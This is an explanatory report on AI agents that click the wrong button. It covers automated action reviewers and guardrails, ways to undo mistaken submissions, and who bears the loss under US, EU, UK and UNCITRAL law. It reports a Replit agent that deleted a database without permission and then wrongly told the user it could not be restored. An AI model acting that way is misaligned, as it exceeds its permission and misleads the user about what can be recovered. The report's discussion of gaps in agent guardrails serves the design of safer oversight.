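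This evidence comes from a company's observations of its own product, mostly in programming, and not from a controlled study. It doesn't show how quickly people stop reading requests, or how many mistakes they then approve. But OpenAI's figures suggest why attention would fade. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex, 720 would have required a person's approval under the manual settings. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them, so a person who approved all 720 without looking would have agreed with it 99% of the time. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and had to stop for the user in three.

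The best way to limit confirmation requests for mis-clicks is probably to require them only for elements that commit an action, such as a payment button. This would leave most of a task uninterrupted, whereas a guardrail that blocks 11% of correct clicks would interrupt a 40-click task several times, usually over harmless controls. The request should also use text that the software has read from the page to name the element and its effect, such as "Pay $480 to Northside Printing", because "Continue?" gives the user almost nothing to check.

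### Checking each action in a sequence

When the model sends several actions together, approving them once at the start is not enough. The software also has to look up each element just before clicking it, because an earlier click may have moved the element.

Key presses need a different lookup from clicks because Enter acts on the active control, which may not be the one under the pointer. The software has to find the active control and work out whether Enter would submit its form. Liu and colleagues' guardrail checks clicks but not the content of typed text, so it could approve a harmless click on a message box and then miss a harmful message typed there.

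If the check blocks an action, the rest of the sequence must not run. With Anthropic's tool, the developer's program can report the blocked click as a failed action and mark every later action as not executed. Claude can then make a new plan based on which actions took place. For an agent that writes scripts, as OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra, the check would have to be part of the function that performs each click. Otherwise, a click could still land on the wrong button after a person has approved a script that looks correct.

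## How can a mistaken submission be undone, and who bears the loss?

After a wrong click takes effect, the user can try to undo it or get someone else to cover the loss. Whether the user can undo it depends mostly on preparations made before the task began, while compensation depends mostly on laws written before AI agents could make purchases.

### Preparing for mistakes in advance

| Preparation | Mistakes it covers | Where it stops |
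|---|---|---|
| Drafts that a person sends | errors in a message or form | a click on "Send", if the agent's account can send |
| Delayed sending | an accidental "Send" or "Submit" | the end of the delay |
| Snapshots and rollback | deleted or overwritten data on the user's own systems | money, messages and data that have left those systems |
| Spending cap | purchases above the limit | unwanted purchases below the limit |
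| Restricted account | every action the account does not allow | actions the task requires |

A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose an email program holds each outgoing message for 30 seconds. In Xu's timing experiment, Claude took 6.5 seconds on average to act on a screenshot, so an agent working at that speed could take about four more actions before the message left. Four actions are enough to cancel the message, but an agent that thinks it clicked something else has no reason to try. A user who reviews the agent's work in the evening would need a delay of several hours. Once the recipient has read the message, the user can only send a correction.

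IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a July 2025 case in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a database without permission. The agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that it could not be restored, but Replit's saved checkpoints (snapshots of a system's state that software can restore later) made recovery possible. The deletion was not a mis-click, but a backup works the same way whatever caused the loss. A user should look for a backup even if the agent reports that the data is gone.

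Rubrik, a security company, sells a "rewind" function that restores files, databases and settings after an agent changes them. Rubrik manager Devvret Rishi told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. Rollback can also erase good work, because restoring an hour-old snapshot discards everything people and agents have done since.

An undo file, which records the original state or the exact steps that would restore it, is more selective. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends using a fixed script for critical changes, and the script can create such a file. An agent that clicks through a program's screens leaves no undo file, unless the program keeps its own history.

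Spending caps limit the size of a loss. In *Security and Trust*, Visa gives the example of a user who tells an agent to buy certain shoes for no more than $100, and says its network checks each purchase against such limits. But a cap that allows the purchase the user has in mind also allows the agent to make it too early. A cap on each purchase also doesn't limit how many purchases the agent makes. An agent that orders a $180 ticket three times spends $540 without breaking a $200 limit, whereas a prepaid card holding $200 would stop the second order.

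OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service launched on 13 November 2026, requires the user to approve each payment with a biometric check such as a face scan. This should stop an accidental order even after the model has clicked the buy button, provided the shop has no other saved card to charge. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells software for payment disputes, reports that spending limits and pre-approved purchases are planned but have no release date. Pre-approval would save the user time but remove the biometric check for the purchases it covers.

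Restricting an agent's account can prevent the loss. An agent that only compares tickets doesn't need a saved card, and without one, a click on "Place order" will probably produce an error. This safeguard doesn't work when the task requires the permission, because an agent that can buy the right ticket can also buy the wrong one.

### Accessibility rules for submissions and small buttons

Website designers already have rules for protecting people from similar mistakes. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), are a standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. Success criterion 3.3.4, which W3C's *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)* (2008) explains, applies to pages that create legal commitments or financial transactions, change or delete a user's stored data, or submit test answers. Each page must meet at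 least one of three conditions:

- **Reversible:** the user can reverse the submission.
- **Checked:** the page checks the data for input errors and lets the user correct them.
- **Confirmed:** the user can review, confirm and correct the information before the final submission.

Making submissions reversible helps agents most, because it works even if nobody expected the submission. W3C's draft *Error prevention* gives the example of a shop that lets customers cancel purchases for up to 24 hours. Checking the data helps least, because after a mis-click every field may be correct and the only mistake is that the form was submitted.

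Confirmation helps if every order has to pass through a review page, but the criterion requires only that a way to review the order is available. A checkout page with "Review order" and "Place order" side by side arguably complies, even though a stray click on "Place order" skips the review. A site also has to meet only one of the three conditions, so a compliant site may not let users cancel an order.

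Criterion 3.3.4 does not cover many ordinary messages. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.6 Error Prevention (All) (Level AAA)* describes a stricter criterion that applies the same three conditions to every page that requires the user to submit information. It is at the highest of the standard's three levels, one above 3.3.4.

Criterion 2.5.8 requires targets, such as buttons, to measure at least 24 by 24 CSS pixels, the units in which browsers lay out a page. Smaller targets can still comply if they have enough space around them, and there are other exceptions. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.8*, the criterion is meant to help people whose physical impairments prevent them from clicking small buttons that are close together.

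This minimum would help agents, but not enough. With the 8-pixel errors assumed in the earlier calculation, a model would still miss a 24-pixel square a quarter of the time. Buttons that meet the minimum size can also touch each other, because the spacing condition applies only to smaller ones. If two 24-pixel buttons touched side by side, about 6% of the clicks aimed at the left one would hit the right one.

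The minimum also applies to the page as the browser displays it, not to the shrunken screenshot that a model may receive.

### A ticket bought by mistake

Suppose a user asks an agent to fill in an order for a $180 concert ticket and stop at the review page. The ticket is non-refundable, and the shop already has the user's card details. The agent aims at "Review order" but clicks "Place order". The user finds the confirmation email an hour later and asks for the money back.

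As of November 2026, no law in force in the United States, the EU or the UK specifically addresses purchases by AI agents, according to Chargeflow. Older contract law therefore determines whether the order binds the user, and older payment law determines whether the bank must treat the charge as unauthorised. A user can win on one question and lose on the other.

### Does the order bind the user?

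Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Under the official comments, this includes acts by the person's "electronic agent", a tool such as a program that reorders stock automatically. The accidental order therefore counts as the user's, at least initially.

Section 10 lets individuals escape the effect of some errors. Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* contains the standard wording, which covers an "error made by the individual" in dealing with another party's electronic agent. Here that agent would be the shop's website. The right exists only if the website gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. On learning of it, the individual must also:

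- promptly tell the shop about the error and that they did not intend the order to bind them
- take reasonable steps to return what they received, or destroy it if the shop asks
- not have used it or gained any benefit from it

The user can probably meet these three requirements by writing to the shop at once and giving up the unused ticket. The shop's no-refund policy doesn't remove the right, because the Act doesn't allow the parties to change this rule by agreement.

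Showing that the individual made the error is harder. The official comments limit the right to human error and treat an electronic agent's error as a system error, which usually falls under the general law of mistake. In one example, a buyer orders 100 widgets, but the buyer's own computer changes the order to 1,000. The comments call this a "change", not an error by the buyer. An agent that turns a request for a review into an order has made a similar change.

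The user could reply that if the agent's click counts as their own act, the agent's error should count as their own error. That argument is easier to make in Nevada, where *NRS 719.270* omits the words "by the individual" and refers only to an error made in dealing with another person's electronic agent.

The outcome could also depend on the website's design. The official comments give a confirmation screen as an example of an opportunity to correct an error. The shop could argue that its "Review order" button led to such a screen. The user could answer that a review page is no real opportunity if a single stray click bypasses it. The Act's wording does not settle this point.

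If section 10 does not apply, the user can still turn to the general law of mistake. When only one party is mistaken, that party can often avoid the contract if the other had reason to know of the mistake. A shop that receives an order for one ticket has no reason to know that the order is a mistake, though it might if the order were for 400.

### The UN model law on unexpected actions

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed unexpected actions by software more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024). The Model Law is a template for national legislation and has no force until a country enacts it.

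Under article 7 of the text that UNCITRAL adopted, an automated system's action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome does not change this. Article 8, which countries can leave out, could still release the user. It prevents the shop from relying on the order if both of these conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action
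- the shop knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it

According to UNCITRAL's guide to the law, article 8 covers programming errors and unexpected results from systems that work as designed. It does not cover a person's own slip, such as a wrong keystroke. An agent's mis-click therefore fits article 8 better than section 10 of the US Act, which was written to address human error.

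The user would probably still lose. AI companies warn that their agents sometimes click in the wrong place, so the shop could argue that the user should have expected a mistake. Under the guide, information about a system is relevant but may not be decisive if the user could not readily understand it. The second condition is a bigger obstacle for the user because the shop received an order that looked like any other.

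### Order buttons and withdrawal in the EU

An EU consumer might escape the contract because of the button's label. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, an order button must make clear that pressing it creates an obligation to pay, for example with the words "order with obligation to pay". If it does not, the contract does not bind the consumer. "Place order" does not mention payment, so the user could argue that the label is inadequate, whether they or the model pressed the button. A shop that used "Pay now" would have a stronger case.

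EU consumers can also withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This would let them reverse many mistaken purchases of ordinary goods, such as the wrong pair of shoes. It would not cover the concert ticket, because the directive excludes leisure services booked for a specific date. For eligible purchases, Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a recent amendment that requires sellers to let consumers withdraw by pressing a button on the website. EU countries had until 19 December 2025 to write it into national law.

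The European Commission proposed rules for shopping agents on 11 November 2026, as part of the Digital Fairness Act. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains that when consumers first use an agent, they would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) gives maximum prices and time limits as examples of criteria that consumers could set.

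A mis-click could bypass even the strictest setting, as it could other confirmations. The provider might then have broken the confirmation rule, which would count as an unfair commercial practice. But the proposal leaves it to national law whether the contract is valid, and William Fry expects 27 legal systems to decide who pays when an agent misreads an instruction. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after it enters into force.

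### Does the payment count as unauthorised?

In the United States, the answer depends partly on how the user paid. Chargeflow gives these limits on a consumer's liability for unauthorised payments:

| | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Regulation E | Regulation Z |
| Authority that makes a payment authorised | actual | actual, implied or apparent |
| Most the consumer can lose | $50 if reported within two business days, then up to $500, with no limit on later transfers if the consumer misses the 60-day deadline | $50 |

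These limits help only if the payment was unauthorised. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) quotes Regulation E's definition of an unauthorised transfer as one started by someone other than the consumer "without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit. It excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account.

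The official interpretation of the rule, in *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, uses the example of a family member or co-worker who receives such access and exceeds the authority given. The consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. (The regulation has since moved to Part 1005.)

Lawyers and banks disagree about how clearly this applies to agents. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls the question between users and their banks "largely settled". In Goodwin's view, anyone who hands credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the result unless the bank broke its own security procedures or had notice that the user had withdrawn permission. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) considers it uncertain how existing consumer rules apply to agent payments. Chargeflow also treats it as an open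 question whether an AI agent counts as a "person" under Regulation E.

This disagreement may matter less than it seems in the ticket case, because the user bears the loss either way. If the agent counts as a person, the user gave that person access, so the exclusion applies. If the agent is only a tool, no other person started the payment, so the payment falls outside the definition.

A better argument is that the user never gave the agent access to the bank account. The agent could use only the ticket shop's website, and the shop held the card details. The bank could answer that a login which lets someone charge a card is an "other means of access". It could also argue that the user received a benefit because they got the ticket.

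Regulation E also requires banks to correct certain errors. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, notes that these include an "incorrect" transfer and warns that banks may bear the risk of agents' mistakes. But the bank in this case sent the right amount to the right shop, so the error was in the order, not the transfer.

If the user paid by credit card, they could also dispute the charge. The payment was probably authorised, because the agent was working in the user's account and would have appeared to the shop to have permission. Goodwin notes that this broad standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority. But consumers can also dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. The shop delivered the ticket as ordered, so the user would have to argue that they never accepted it. If the card issuer agreed, the shop would normally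 bear the loss.

Businesses have less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers wire transfers and commercial payment orders, lets a bank and its customer agree on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A company whose AI agent sends a wire transfer by mis-clicking may therefore have no claim against its bank.

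The UK Treasury has asked whether its rules on consent and liability need to change for payments made by AI agents. The consultation closed on 6 October 2026, and Chargeflow found no response by mid-November.

### What card networks and merchants say

Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). According to Chargeflow, the October edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for any action by an "Agentic Payment Provider", a company whose agent pays on the user's behalf. TinyFish, which builds web agents, quotes the rule as applying "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

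The same rules also require the provider to obtain the cardholder's consent, use only criteria that the cardholder has set, and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. An agent that buys a ticket when the user asked only for a review has not followed those criteria, but the rules contain no new procedure for disputing such a purchase.

It is also unclear whether these rules cover the ticket case. They concern providers that store a payment credential or act on payment instructions, whereas the agent clicked a button in a shop that already had the card details. FBT Gibbons, a law firm, says that agent purchases do not fit neatly into the card networks' two existing categories. In one, the cardholder takes part at the moment of payment, and in the other, the merchant charges the card later under an earlier permission. A click in the user's own browser would probably look like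 the first kind.

Mastercard requires clear user intent, secure credentials and a verifiable agent, but Chargeflow found nothing in Mastercard's published principles about who pays for a mistake. Mastercard is also testing a score that estimates how likely it is that an agent started a payment, so agents' purchases are evidently not always easy to recognise. Worldpay, a payment processor, says the division of liability between merchants, card issuers and agent platforms is largely unresolved for disputes beyond straightforward fraud.

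Large merchants can use contracts to shift the risk to agent platforms, according to Goodwin, but smaller ones are less likely to have the bargaining power. Payment processors can penalise or drop a merchant that has too many reversed payments. A small merchant may therefore prefer to refund a $180 ticket even if its terms allow it to refuse, especially if it can resell the seat.

### A claim against the agent's provider

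If the shop and the bank both refuse, the user may still have a claim against the company that provides the agent. Visa's rule on cardholder responsibility does not prevent this. Goodwin explains that a provider following the network's rules can still face claims for breach of contract or for exceeding the user's instructions. UNCITRAL's guide likewise leaves claims against the provider of an automated system to be decided under other law.

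Goodwin considers this the main unsettled question in US law. It expects most disputes to concern details the user never specified, such as a flight connection too short to be usable. The ticket case is clearer because the user told the agent to stop before buying. But the provider's terms may limit what it has to pay, and the user would have to prove what happened.

According to Goodwin, such a case would depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The most useful record would show the instruction to stop at the review page, the model's stated intention to click "Review order" and click coordinates that fell inside the "Place order" button. A log containing only the click and the confirmation email would look the same as the log of a user who had asked for the ticket and then changed their mind.
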